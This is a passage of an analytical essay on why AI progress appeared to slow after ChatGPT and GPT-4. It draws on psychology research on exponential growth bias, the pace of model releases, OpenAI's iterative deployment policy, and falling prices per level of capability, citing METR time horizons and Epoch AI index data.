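By the time ChatGPT came out, people who followed AI closely had been watching language models improve for years. The forecaster Wildeford recalls in *GPT-5* that GPT-2, in 2019, was the first that could write coherent paragraphs and roughly stay on topic. GPT-3 could do some rudimentary reasoning if the user gave it a few examples first. By 2021 OpenAI had a version that followed plain instructions, called text-davinci-001, and InstructGPT came after that. Hardly anyone outside the field tried these models.

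Kwa and colleagues put GPT-2's time horizon at two seconds. GPT-3.5's 36 seconds is about four doublings longer. People in the field saw that improvement in several steps over nearly four years, while newcomers saw all of it on the day they first opened ChatGPT. At one doubling every six months, a company would have to withhold its new models for about two years to offer the public another improvement of that size in one day, and its competitors would have to do the same.

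OpenAI's staff didn't expect much from the launch. Some of them bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000, according to an employee's account that the programmer and blogger Willison (2023) posted. ChatGPT reached a million users in five days. Guessing the number of users isn't the same as judging the technology, but people who had worked with these models for years evidently didn't expect a chat version to amaze anybody.

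Insiders and the public also seem to have ranked ChatGPT and GPT-4 in opposite orders. Obsolete suggests that GPT-4 may have mattered more to insiders because it was reliable enough to build products on. Outside the labs, the statistician Scharth judged GPT-4 notable but not groundbreaking in *Evolution not revolution*, written within days of its release. This would make sense if people judge later models against the first one they encounter. People who already knew GPT-3.5 saw little new in ChatGPT and a lot in GPT-4, while people who had just met ChatGPT saw GPT-4 as a better version of something they already had. These are only a handful of opinions, though, and Obsolete also describes early users as astonished by GPT-4.

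The feeling that nothing since has been as big as ChatGPT may be right. Most people have no use for a model until it can follow instructions, and then they can use it for hundreds of things, so a modest technical gain can make a huge practical difference if it crosses that threshold. Obsolete makes the same point about thresholds and adds that later gains have fewer new uses left to open up. But it would be a mistake to treat what a newcomer saw on the first day as a normal amount of progress, and to conclude from every smaller release afterwards that progress had slowed.

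### How people extrapolate growth

Both ideas assume that people project forwards from what they saw first. In 1975 the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria tested how people do this with numbers. They showed participants five figures from a growing series, such as 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked them to extend it. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before. According to Teichman and Zamir (2022), 90% of participants gave an answer below half the correct one, and two-thirds gave one below a tenth of it. The tendency to underestimate this kind of growth is called exponential growth bias.

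Wagenaar found that a simple formula described the answers well. If the true growth factor is e^b per step, people continue the series with a factor of about α·e^(βb), where α is 1 or slightly more and β is usually below 0.2. In the series above, b is 1, so people who had watched a number grow by 170% a year continued it as if it would grow by little more than 20%.

In *On getting it right by being wrong*, Hamann (2022) calls the 1975 study "seriously flawed" and treats it as a case of researchers themselves underestimating exponential growth. But there is other evidence for the bias. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) asked 521 people to extend trends in scatterplots, by pointing or by giving a number. Participants extended linear trends accurately but consistently underestimated noisy exponential ones.

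Wagenaar and Timmers ran an experiment that comes closer to the newcomer's situation. In *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, they gave 128 psychology students in Leiden the same curves with three, five or seven points on them. For example, one group saw 3, 20 and 148, while another saw 3, 5, 10, 20, 39, 76 and 148. The students had 20 seconds to predict the value after another period of the same length.

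Students gave worse answers when they saw more data points. The correct answer for this curve is about 8,100, but the lines that Wagenaar and Timmers fitted to the answers imply a typical guess of around 780 with three points, 440 with five and 320 with seven. Students who saw three points were no better at sensing the growth rate, but the few large jumps gave them a general feeling that the answer would be large.

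Newcomers had seen two models, ChatGPT and GPT-4, with a large jump between them, while people who had followed every model since GPT-2 had seen many smaller jumps. If the result carries over, newcomers would have expected more progress over the next few years than veterans did, as the baseline explanation requires.

But even the students with three points guessed about a tenth of the right answer, which counts against the explanation. The time horizon had grown by 264 seconds in the 3.5 months to March 2023. A newcomer who projected that growth as a straight line would have expected it to reach about 41 minutes by August 2025. GPT-5's time horizon was more than three times that, so a newcomer who thought like the students should have been pleasantly surprised. This fits Quinnipiac's poll, in which 51% of Americans said AI was moving faster than they had expected, much better than it fits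 widespread disappointment.

People see accelerating growth as linear when they look back as well as when they look ahead. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, participants in March 2020 guessed the total number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. Their average answers lay almost on a straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and they underestimated the growth by 45.7%. Somebody who remembers AI in this way would overrate the early models and underrate the recent ones. They could easily miss an acceleration, but they would still remember steady progress rather than a slowdown.

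These findings may not apply well to AI users. The participants saw exact numbers, while users have only a vague impression of how good a model is. Nobody asked the participants whether growth had slowed. Expecting growth to level off is also reasonable outside a laboratory, because most exponential trends eventually do.

How people receive the information may matter as much as when they started. The experiment in *Intuition and exponential growth* (2021) gave one group growth rates and another doubling times, and the second group underestimated exponential growth much less. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (Timmers and Wagenaar, 1977) found that people also do considerably better with a falling series than with a rising one. Specialists who follow METR's chart are used to thinking in doublings, while most newcomers have never heard of the chart. Part of the difference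 between the two groups may therefore come from the units they think in, and that part would remain even if they had started on the same day.

### Who saw the fast interval?

Most newcomers never experienced the jump from ChatGPT to GPT-4. At launch, OpenAI offered GPT-4 only to paying subscribers, whose use was capped, and to developers from a waiting list. Wildeford estimates that about 98% of ChatGPT's users were on the free version in August 2025, with roughly 12 to 14 million paying out of 700 million weekly users. The share may have been different in 2023, but free users were surely the large majority then too. A few of them will have used GPT-4 in Bing, Microsoft's search engine, which was already running it. Going by Pew's surveys, most Americans who had used ChatGPT by 2026 started after the fast interval was over.

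A free user who started on the first day had a different history. Their first big upgrade in ChatGPT was GPT-4o in May 2024. METR gives it a horizon of 9.2 minutes on the original tasks, so from ChatGPT to GPT-4o the free user saw the horizon double every 4.4 months. If they had then got GPT-5 at full strength, it would have doubled every 3.8 months over the next 15 months, so progress would not have slowed. But according to Wildeford, the free version of GPT-5 apparently didn't do the extended thinking, so its horizon was probably shorter than the published one. Either way, this user never saw anything close to a doubling every 1.1 months.

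The short interval therefore can't explain much about ordinary users. It better explains the views of people who followed the news, who could read about the bar exam without paying for a subscription. The consumer-technology article *Waiting for ChatGPT to improve* shows this reasoning almost step by step. It puts the gap between ChatGPT and GPT-4 at "only five months" (it was three and a half), contrasts this with the wait from March 2023 until o1 in December 2024, and raises the question of why development has started to slow. It treats the first gap as normal and omits the 34 months between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

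One article can't show how common this reasoning is. But the belief in a slowdown was strongest in the press, and journalists are more likely than most users to have followed both launches.

### What long-standing observers saw

The starting point can't be the whole explanation, because some people who had followed AI for longer, including Gary Marcus, also saw a slowdown. People at OpenAI noticed a lull too. On the first anniversary of GPT-4, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked there, wrote in a remark posted by Willison that it would have been "the slowest 12 months of AI progress for quite some time to come". He was mainly boasting about what was coming, but he also conceded that the year had been slow by the standards he expected.

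METR's figures support this, at least for OpenAI's main chat models. Between March 2023 and May 2024, the horizon rose from 5.4 minutes for GPT-4 to 9.2 minutes for GPT-4o. At that rate, a doubling would take a year and a half. The true pace may have been faster, because the ranges for the two models overlap and OpenAI had designed GPT-4o partly to be fast and cheap. Still, even someone who wasn't a newcomer and was used to a doubling every 6.7 months had good reason to think in mid-2024 that progress had slowed.

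By August 2025, a long baseline mattered more. From GPT-4o to GPT-5 the horizon doubled every 3.8 months, which more than made up for the slow year. Wildeford had used the past trend to predict GPT-5's horizon before METR published it. His central forecast was 2 hours 54 minutes, with a 90% range of 1.4 to 4.4 hours, and the result was 2 hours 17 minutes, well within that range. He found the model unexciting, and reported that testers he trusted did too, but he concluded that AI was progressing exactly as fast as he had thought. Several newspapers took the same launch as a sign that progress had stalled. Writing down his forecast in advance probably helped him as much as his longer memory did.

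### People who started later

The baseline explanation predicts how progress should look to people who arrived after the fast interval. METR's doubling times depend a good deal on the starting date. The horizon has doubled about every 196 days since 2019. On the revised estimates, it doubled every 131 days for models released since 2023 and every 89 days for those released since 2024. So the later people started, the faster progress should look to them, as long as they judge by the whole period they have seen. Only someone who still compares progress with the first few months of 2023 would see a slowdown.

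People who first took AI seriously because of the coding agents of late 2025 and early 2026, which write and run programs with little supervision, are probably especially optimistic about progress. Claude Opus 4.6's estimated horizon was double that of GPT-5.2, which was only two months older. Lee thinks this result, though uncertain, did a lot to create an impression that progress was accelerating. If so, these people's experience was the opposite of what GPT-5's critics described, even though the models they saw came out only a few months after GPT-5.

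They may also be disappointed in the same way. Anyone who took a doubling every two months as normal would see the pace fall by about half if it returned to one every 131 days. Nobody seems to have surveyed this group. A poll asking people when they started using AI and whether they think progress is speeding up or slowing down would test the baseline effect far better than anything available now.

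## Many small releases instead of a few large ones

Newcomers who ignore the first months of 2023 can still think progress has slowed, because each new model now improves less on the last one. Improvements can get smaller even while progress speeds up, because the size of each one is the pace of progress multiplied by the time since the last release. If companies release models five times as often and the pace doubles, each improvement will be 40% as big as before.

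### The arithmetic

In July 2026 Epoch AI worked out how long each model had held the top score on its capabilities index, the ECI. GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. The next 17 leaders lasted a median of about seven weeks, and none reached 100 days. Epoch AI had estimated in December 2025 that growth in the top score sped up from 8.3 points a year before April 2024 to 15.5 points a year after it.

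At 8.3 points a year, 352 days of progress add up to 8 points. At 15.5 points a year, seven weeks add up to about 2. The pace nearly doubled, but the typical step between releases shrank by three-quarters. If METR's time horizon doubles with roughly every five points, an eight-point step would triple the length of the tasks a model can manage, and a two-point step would increase it by about a third.

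The two-point step is realistic. In the scores that Epoch AI used in September 2026, the median gap between one leader and the next, from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5, is 2.0 points. The eight-point step is hypothetical, because other companies spent the year after GPT-4 catching up, and Claude 3 Opus then beat it by only 0.3 points. The closest real example is the one-year step from GPT-3.5 in March 2022 to GPT-4 in March 2023, which Epoch puts at about 7 points. That figure is rough, because the two models' error ranges overlap.

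On METR's original estimates, GPT-5's time horizon was 25 times GPT-4's but only 1.5 times that of o3, which had become publicly available less than four months earlier. GPT-5 looks like a huge advance compared with GPT-4 and a minor update compared with o3, but both comparisons imply that the horizon was doubling about every six months.

Interconnects' *GPT-5 and the arc of progress*, written at the model's launch, gives frequent small releases as the reason progress on benchmarks had "felt slowed for a while". It also expects abilities to develop more slowly than products, so its explanation is unlikely to come from an enthusiast's wish to play down bad news.

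### Why companies release more often

Competition is one reason companies now release smaller improvements more often. OpenAI had no real rival when it released ChatGPT, but by August 2025 other companies were beating the best existing model almost every month, according to Obsolete. A company that expects a competitor to overtake it within weeks has little to gain from saving up its improvements for one big launch.

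OpenAI also often overtook its own models. In Epoch's September data, OpenAI made 12 of the 17 models that took the lead after GPT-4, Anthropic made three and Google made two. Eight of OpenAI's 12 took the lead from another OpenAI model. GPT-5 Pro, for example, passed GPT-5 by 0.3 points after two months.

Companies also began releasing finished models sooner. OpenAI held GPT-4 for about seven months after training it, but later models came out almost as soon as they were ready. One exception was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic held back. By the time the public got its successor, Claude Fable 5, OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 Pro, and Fable 5's lead on the index was only 0.8 points.

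OpenAI also has a policy of releasing improvements in steps, which it calls iterative deployment. In 2023 it argued that a gradual transition to AGI would be better than a sudden one because it would give people and institutions time to understand and regulate the technology. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, from March 2025, adds that releasing in steps lets the company learn from each system how to make the next one safe.

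Altman explained the policy in March 2024, when he still thought OpenAI's steps were too big. In *Transcript for Sam Altman*, the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him whether there would be more leaps like ChatGPT. Altman replied that progress felt continuous to him. When Fridman said it looked like a series of leaps from outside, Altman took this as a sign that OpenAI was getting something wrong. He said that AI and surprise don't go together, and that the company might have to release models "even more iteratively", perhaps including GPT-5. Its goal was "not to have shock updates to the world".

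Fridman joked about versions 4.71 and 4.72, and said that people like milestones. OpenAI later released GPT-5.1 through GPT-5.6 within eight months. Altman also said that OpenAI had many other things to release before a model like GPT-5, and it released GPT-4o, o1, o3 and GPT-4.5 first. So a newcomer who found GPT-5 less shocking than GPT-4 was reacting much as Altman had hoped.

The policy also suits OpenAI commercially, so safety may not be the main reason for it. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history in the March 2025 document. He thought the document biased OpenAI towards releasing a model unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger.

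Garrison Lovely has a different objection. Iterative deployment is supposed to give society time to respond, but society has to notice the progress first. Lovely credits ChatGPT and GPT-4 with making people notice. Within months of GPT-4's release, prominent researchers called for a six-month pause, and the heads of the main AI companies signed a statement about the risk of extinction. But he argues in Obsolete that the media and the public now dismiss each small improvement as insignificant, so iterative deployment may defeat its own purpose.

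His example is the open-weight models that OpenAI released in August 2025, which anyone can download and modify. OpenAI tested whether they would help someone make a biological weapon, and concluded that they might add marginally to what existing open models could do. Lovely worries that a company could truthfully say this about every release until one of them could guide a person through the whole process, and nobody can recall a model once it is public. That would repeat the mistake people make about GPT-5, which is to judge a model by how much it improves on earlier ones instead of by what it can do.

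But Lovely may be too optimistic about large steps. If OpenAI had released nothing between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the public would have seen no sign of progress for 29 months, and talk of AI hitting a wall would probably have been louder for most of that time. GPT-5 would then have been the kind of shock Altman wanted to avoid, and governments would have had no warning.

### Comparing models with their rivals

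People tend to compare a new model with the best available alternative. This is the right comparison for choosing a model, but its meaning as a measure of progress changed between 2023 and 2025 because the alternatives became much better and newer.

When GPT-4 came out, it was 11 points ahead of the strongest model from another company in Epoch AI's data, Google's PaLM, which was almost a year old and which the public couldn't use. When GPT-5 came out, it was 3 points ahead of its strongest rival, Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI had released a month earlier. GPT-5 looked even less impressive next to OpenAI's own recent models, as these figures from Epoch AI show.

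| GPT-5 compared with | Age of that model at GPT-5's launch | GPT-5's lead on the index |
|---|---|---|
| o3-pro | 2 months | 2.5 points |
| o3 | 4 months | 2.9 points |
| o1 | 8 months | 7.3 points |
| GPT-4o | 15 months | 21.2 points |
| GPT-4 | 29 months | 23.8 points |

A reviewer who had been using o3-pro and a person who had only ever used GPT-4o could disagree completely about GPT-5 and both be right. (The scores are for GPT-5 at high reasoning effort, which many users didn't get.)

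GPT-5's 2.5-point gain over o3-pro took 58 days, a rate of almost 16 points a year and nearly twice the pace before April 2024. So even the least favorable comparison in the table is no evidence of a slowdown after adjusting for time. It is also poor evidence of an acceleration, because the index can't establish that GPT-5 was better. GPT-5 scored 150, and Epoch's 90% range for o3-pro is 146 to 151. Epoch acknowledges that several changes at the top fall within the margin of error, and that counting only the clear ones would moderately lengthen the leads.

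This problem persisted in September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra took the lead from Claude Fable 5.1 by two points, according to Epoch AI. It was 16 points ahead of GPT-5, which was 13 months old. OpenAI's president called it a generational leap, which was fair in comparison with GPT-5, but it was a step of the usual size from what people could already use.

### Large steps without a new number

The two biggest steps since GPT-4 were each about as large as the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. OpenAI's o1-mini, released with o1-preview in September 2024, beat the previous leader by 6.6 points, and the full o1 added another 6.0 in December.

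Small steps can't explain the first wave of stories about AI hitting a wall, which came in November 2024. Those stories were about the older kind of model, but OpenAI had put its biggest advance into a new kind with an unfamiliar name. People waiting for GPT-5 had no obvious reason to think a model called o1-mini was it. Wildeford later thought o1 should have been called GPT-5, because it was the closest thing to a real change of approach since GPT-4. He also passed on a rumour that OpenAI had considered giving that name to GPT-4.5, o1 and o3, but decided none was good enough.

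The announcement of o3 on 20 December 2024 is Lovely's main example of progress that the press overlooked. The best score on what may have been the hardest mathematics benchmark for AI rose from 2% to 25% within months. On SWE-bench Verified, the programming test, o3 scored about 72%, up from a best score of 4.4% a year earlier. OpenAI also reported that o3 beat human experts by nearly 20% on advanced science questions in their own fields.

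Lovely wrote in Obsolete that most big news sites didn't mention the announcement, and that the next day The New York Times, WIRED, The Wall Street Journal and Bloomberg all had headlines suggesting that AI was slowing down. This was his impression, not a systematic count, and he accepted that the articles contained important reporting. There were also ordinary reasons for thin coverage, since the announcement came on the Friday before Christmas and the public couldn't try the model.

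The delay in releasing o3 also made the step look smaller. The released version scored 4.4 points more than o1, which had come out in full about two weeks before o3 was announced. But by the time o3 reached the public in April 2025, Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro, so o3 scored only 2.4 points more than the best model already available. Wildeford found the release underwhelming after the December results.

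If OpenAI had called o3 GPT-5, journalists would have compared it with GPT-4, which scored 21 points lower. The model that OpenAI did call GPT-5 was better still, but by then most of the improvement was already familiar. Small steps therefore explain the impression of a slowdown well in August 2025, when none of the last four leaders had gained more than 2.5 points, but they explain it in November 2024 only when combined with OpenAI's naming.

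### Noticing gradual change

Psychologists call the smallest change a person can reliably detect the just-noticeable difference. For weight or brightness, it depends on the senses, but for a chatbot it depends more on luck, because a better model still fails at some tasks and a worse one still succeeds at others.

The index formula can be used to estimate how much luck matters. On the ARC-AGI puzzles, an eight-point step can raise a model's score by at most about 40 percentage points, from 30% to 70%, and a two-point step by at most about 10, from 45% to 55%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the larger difference at the usual 5% significance level, a user would have to try about 20 puzzles with each model. Detecting the smaller one would take about 350, around 17 times as many. Users also judge the quality of an answer, which tells them more than a pass or a fail, but few make anything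 like 350 comparisons before they form an opinion.

Several steps that are each too small to notice add up to an obvious change if people remember where they started. Research on the weather suggests that they often don't. "Shifting baselines" is the name for a gradual change in what people accept as normal. *The linguistic and emotional effects of weather on UK social media users* reports that Moore and colleagues (2019) found people remark on unusual temperatures less over time, as their idea of normal weather adjusts over about five years. But people continued to dislike those temperatures as much as before.

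AI users may similarly stop remarking on abilities they still rely on, but the five-year figure is unlikely to apply to AI. Daily changes in the weather hide a slow trend, whereas companies announce new models and release them on known dates. People can also ignore a new model for months, which they can't do with the weather. And a user could in principle put the same question to an old model and a new one, unless the company has withdrawn the old one, as OpenAI briefly did with GPT-4o.

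Someone who always compares AI with last month's AI will think it is improving slowly, but they will have thought so all along. To think progress has slowed, they also have to remember a step that felt much bigger than the recent ones. For many newcomers, that step was ChatGPT or GPT-4.

### More releases also mean more news

Each release brings headlines about a new record. A person who reads such a headline every few weeks might instead conclude that AI is advancing quickly, however small the steps are.

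Research on hot weather offers some evidence for this. *Record-breaking heat days disproportionately influence heat perceptions* (Hyde and Albarracín, 2023) matched American survey answers to local temperature data. Each day in 2022 that broke a county's heat record made people there more likely to think that excessive heat was getting worse, even after the researchers controlled for average temperatures and the number of extremely hot days. Sixteen record days made about as much difference as being a Democrat instead of an independent. People can feel that a day is very hot, but they probably learn from the news that it broke a record, just as they probably learn from the news that a model has topped a benchmark.

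Researchers have to guard against a similar illusion. Suppose AI companies improve their models steadily by 8 points a year and release one a year. On average, the best public model will be about 4 points behind the companies' latest work. If they switch to a release every seven weeks, the average gap will shrink to half a point. The public record will show 3.5 points of extra progress during the switch, although the companies are working no faster.

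Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) deals with this by drawing straight lines between successive record-holders, so that a longer wait doesn't look like a standstill followed by a jump. It still found an acceleration on three of its four measures. But this method can't correct for companies releasing models sooner after training, which would also have temporarily made public progress look faster than it was.

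The polls give a rough test of which effect is stronger on the public. In both Public First's survey of Americans in the spring of 2024 and Quinnipiac's poll in March 2026, 51% said AI was moving faster than they had expected. GPT-4 had only just lost a lead of almost a year at the time of the first poll, while the lead changed about every seven weeks in the two years before the second. If small steps hid progress from people, the share should have fallen, and if constant news made AI seem faster, it should have risen. Perhaps the two effects cancelled out, or neither was large, or people had come to expect more.

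At the recent rate of about 14 points a year, a person who tries the best chatbot once a year sees a 14-point step every time, while a person who tries each new leader sees steps of about 2 points. If small steps explain the belief in a slowdown, it should be strongest among people who follow AI closely, whereas constant news should make those same people the most impressed by its speed. In August 2025 the belief was strongest among journalists and other people who kept up with every launch, and there is little sign of it in polls of the general public. This favours the small-steps explanation, but it also means that small steps explain the opinions of attentive newcomers much better than those of the casual users who make up the majority.

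## Progress that went into lower prices

When a developer finds a more efficient way to train or run models, it can sell the same quality for less, better quality for the same price, or a mix of the two. People who judge AI by its answers notice only the better quality. If developers used much of the efficiency they gained after GPT-4 to cut prices, progress would have seemed to slow to anyone who didn't see those prices.

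### Price and quality on one graph

Businesses that build products on a model usually pay by the token, which is a word or part of a word. OpenAI's rule of thumb is that 100 tokens make about 75 words. AI companies quote prices per million tokens and charge separately for the tokens a model reads and the tokens it writes. A single combined price is usually an average of the two that assumes three tokens read for every one written.

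On a graph with price along the bottom and quality up the side, each model on sale is a point. A line through the best model at each price slopes upwards, because better models generally cost more. Progress moves this line up and to the left.

Epoch AI's price data include ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. In March 2023, GPT-3.5 Turbo cost $2.00 and had a rating of 1,106, while GPT-4 cost $37.50 and had a rating of 1,186. By October 2024, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, a small Google model, cost $0.07 and had a rating of 1,211. The price of a model rated at least as high as GPT-4 had fallen by a factor of more than 500 in 19 months.

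A customer who kept paying about $2 could instead have moved straight up the graph to a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro rated 1,301. On this kind of scale, voters prefer a model with a 195-point lead about three times in four, so that customer would probably have noticed the difference. A customer who replaced GPT-4 with the $0.07 model would have seen about the same quality as before, although progress had moved the line just as far.

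### From GPT-4 to GPT-5

OpenAI cut prices while improving its models. According to Obsolete, a million tokens cost $37.50 with GPT-4 and $3.44 with GPT-5, an elevenfold fall in 29 months, or about 2.7-fold a year. Over the same period, scores on a composite of leading benchmarks rose from 25 to 69 out of 100.

The mix changed a lot along the way, though, as Epoch AI's price for GPT-4o and METR's original time horizons show.

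| Model | Release | Price per million tokens | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | $37.50 | 5.4 minutes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | $7.50 | 9.2 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | $3.44 | 137 minutes |

Lower prices are a good explanation for the lull between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, when the price fell fivefold and the horizon grew only 1.7-fold. From GPT-4o to GPT-5, the price roughly halved and the horizon grew 15-fold.

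Lower prices are a poor explanation for the disappointment with GPT-5. OpenAI had already cut GPT-4o's price to $4.38 in August 2024, so GPT-5 was only about a fifth cheaper per token than the model it replaced. It could also cost more per answer, because a reasoning model writes many tokens that the user never reads. GPT-5's automatic routing may be an exception, since sending easy questions to the quick version saved OpenAI money but kept some users from seeing the better one.

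### How fast the price of a given ability falls

Several groups have tried to measure how quickly the price of a fixed level of AI ability falls. For its 2025 estimate, Epoch AI took a score that a model had reached on a benchmark, found the cheapest model that could match it at each later date, and fitted a trend to the prices. It repeated this for many scores on six benchmarks. Prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold.

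In a typical case, the price of matching GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, fell from $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023 to $15 that November, $0.50 in March 2024 and $0.12 by December 2024. The fastest price drops all began after January 2024, and Epoch AI warned that they might not last.

Stanford's AI Index popularized another of these figures. It reports that the price of using a model that matches GPT-3.5's score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, fell more than 280-fold in under two years, from $20 to $0.07. The same two prices appear in Epoch AI's data, so this isn't independent confirmation.

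These early estimates leave out reasoning models and use the price per token, which misses any change in how many tokens an answer takes. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) instead used the cost of running a whole benchmark. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of reaching a given score in science and mathematics fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year. The estimate for programming was similar, but so uncertain that the cost may not have fallen at all. High scores got cheaper much faster than low ones. On GPQA Diamond, the cost fell 31-fold a year for models in the top band of scores and only 1.7-fold for those in the bottom band.

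The newest large estimate comes from *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), a report for Epoch AI. It uses five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, and finds that the cost of a given score has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) calculates that this is four times as fast as the fall in the price of DNA sequencing and 18 times as fast as the fall in the price of lithium batteries. The comparison's chart follows a single score on GPQA Diamond, and its AI prices from before 2023 are extrapolated, as Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* points out.

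*The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) quotes the report's most striking example. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. (This was probably the small version, o3-mini, since the full o3 came out in April.) By mid-2026, GPT-5.6 Luna got about the same score for 0.04 cents a question, a roughly 725-fold drop in under 18 months.

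That is much faster than 13-fold a year, partly because the cost of a new level of ability falls fastest at first. It initially falls by 66% a quarter, and two years later by 32% a quarter, according to TGRT Haber's *Tarihin en hızlı ucuzlayan teknolojisi yapay zeka oldu*, a Turkish news report on the study. Those rates work out at about 75-fold and 5-fold a year.

The cost of using AI for practical tasks has also fallen sharply. The lowest cost of solving 60% of the Aider programming benchmark fell from $186.50 in December 2024 to $4.80 in August 2025, according to *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026). *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) repeated a test of 690 office tasks on which GPT-4 had been the best model in 2024. It found that Qwen3.5, a Chinese model, now does better than GPT-4 for about a hundredth of the cost.

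All these estimates follow the cheapest model that reaches a fixed score. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, used 21,024 list prices to study the whole market instead. From January 2025 to July 2026, the average price per token of the models on sale rose by about 7% a year. Adjusted for the models' ability, it fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% range from 10% to 59%.

| Estimate | Period | What it follows | Annual fall |
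|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 | 2021 to early 2025 | Cheapest price per token for a given score | 9-fold to 900-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | April 2024 to November 2025 | Cost of running a benchmark, for a given score | 5-fold to 10-fold |
| Roodman | 2023 to 2026 | Cheapest cost of a given score | 13-fold |
| Zhu | January 2025 to July 2026 | Average price per token, adjusted for ability | 1.7-fold |

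Zhu found that the entire adjusted fall in price came from better models, which arrived at about the same price as the ones they surpassed. So since early 2025 developers have mostly sold better quality at the same price, which is progress users can see. A customer who is happy with last year's quality can get the huge price falls by switching to the cheapest model that provides it, but most models on sale didn't fall in price that much.

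All four estimates would exaggerate the fall in prices if developers had tuned small models to the benchmarks. Zhu found signs of such contamination in six of the nine benchmarks he could check. Leaving out those six hardly changed the ranking of the models, but under two of his three methods the estimated fall in prices became considerably slower.

### How the models became cheaper

A company can lower its prices by improving its technology or by cutting its profit margin. Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate the two by looking at open-weight models, since competition should keep their prices close to the cost of running them. Better methods cut costs about threefold each year, more than cheaper hardware or tighter margins did.

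Many of the better methods make models smaller. A model's size is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. A smaller model needs less computation for each token, so it is usually cheaper and faster. OpenAI has never disclosed the size of GPT-4 or GPT-4o. Epoch AI estimated in late 2024, mainly from speed and price, that GPT-4o had around 200 billion parameters. The usual figure for the original GPT-4, about 1.8 trillion, comes from leaks. If both figures are roughly right, OpenAI replaced GPT-4 with a model about a ninth of its size that people rated more highly.

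Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) describes how a small model can match an older, larger one. In distillation, a developer has a large model write out its reasoning on many problems and trains a small model to imitate it. Developers can also train models to reason more briefly. To solve about 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini used 43 million tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 used 5 million that December. Each of GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold. Heavily distilled models seem to be more brittle, however, so a user may find one worse than its scores suggest.

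GPT-4.5, by contrast, was very large, slow and expensive to run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used more computation to train it than to train GPT-5, although OpenAI has disclosed neither amount. If the estimate is right, OpenAI seems to have chosen a model for GPT-5 that it could afford to offer to hundreds of millions of people, though some critics take the smaller training run as a sign that scaling had failed. The industry as a whole kept paying for larger runs. According to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, the estimated cost of the most expensive one has risen about tenfold since GPT-4.

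### Who notices a lower price

Developers who pay by the token see a price cut on their next bill. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) found that between 2020 and 2026 the token price halved about every 1.1 years for the cheapest class of models and about every 1.6 years for mid-range models. A company that uses a model to sort a million customer emails a month has good reason to call this progress, even if the sorting gets no better.

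Free ChatGPT users paid nothing for GPT-3.5 and pay nothing now. Plus subscribers paid $20 a month in 2023 and still paid $20 when GPT-5 came out. Neither group's price changed, even though the cost of answering their questions fell sharply.

But the savings can still reach them as better models. OpenAI would have struggled to offer free users GPT-4 on the same scale as GPT-4o, which cost a fifth as much per token. In the GPQA Diamond example, $20 a month pays for about 67 questions at 30 cents each, or 50,000 at 0.04 cents. Most questions are easier than these, and a company's own costs are lower than its list prices, but it would clearly have to set strict limits on the more expensive model and almost none on the cheaper one.

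For free users, progress that goes into lower prices is therefore more delayed than hidden. They can't see a company making a given quality cheaper, but they see the result once the company puts that quality in the free version. To them, AI seemed to stand still for the 14 months before GPT-4o and then improve suddenly when it came out.

Subscribers may even feel that AI is getting more expensive. Xataka's *La Ley de Moore se queda corta* notes that the usage credits in paid plans from OpenAI and Anthropic seem to go less far with each new top model. The price of a given ability is still falling, but subscribers tend to spend their credits on the newest model, which often does more work per answer.

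### Rising costs at the frontier

The best models have become much more expensive to run. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running a benchmark's record-holding model rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. This can happen even while prices fall. In their example, computation becomes ten times cheaper, but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much of it, so the new record costs ten times as much as the old one. In an extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 at its highest setting on the ARC-AGI puzzles.

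Some of the progress at the frontier came from spending more on each answer. On GPQA Diamond, Gundlach and colleagues found that scores improved only about half as fast when they held the cost of running the test constant. Scores for the best models below a fixed cost had leveled off by November 2025. Users whose free model had to stay within a fixed budget could therefore have seen a real slowdown in science questions while record scores kept rising. The budget made much less difference in mathematics and programming, where a model that cost $0.10 to test matched a $1.00 model about three months later. The plateau in science may not have lasted, given how cheaply GPT-5.6 Luna scored 75% in 2026.

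Researchers disagree about whether rising costs will make the best AI too expensive for most people. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that recent training methods work largely by getting models to write longer outputs, which companies must pay for every time someone uses the model, whereas they pay for training only once. Epoch AI accepts much of this but replies that any given task is expensive only temporarily, because the cost of a given level of ability falls 5- to 10-fold a year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $500 two years later.

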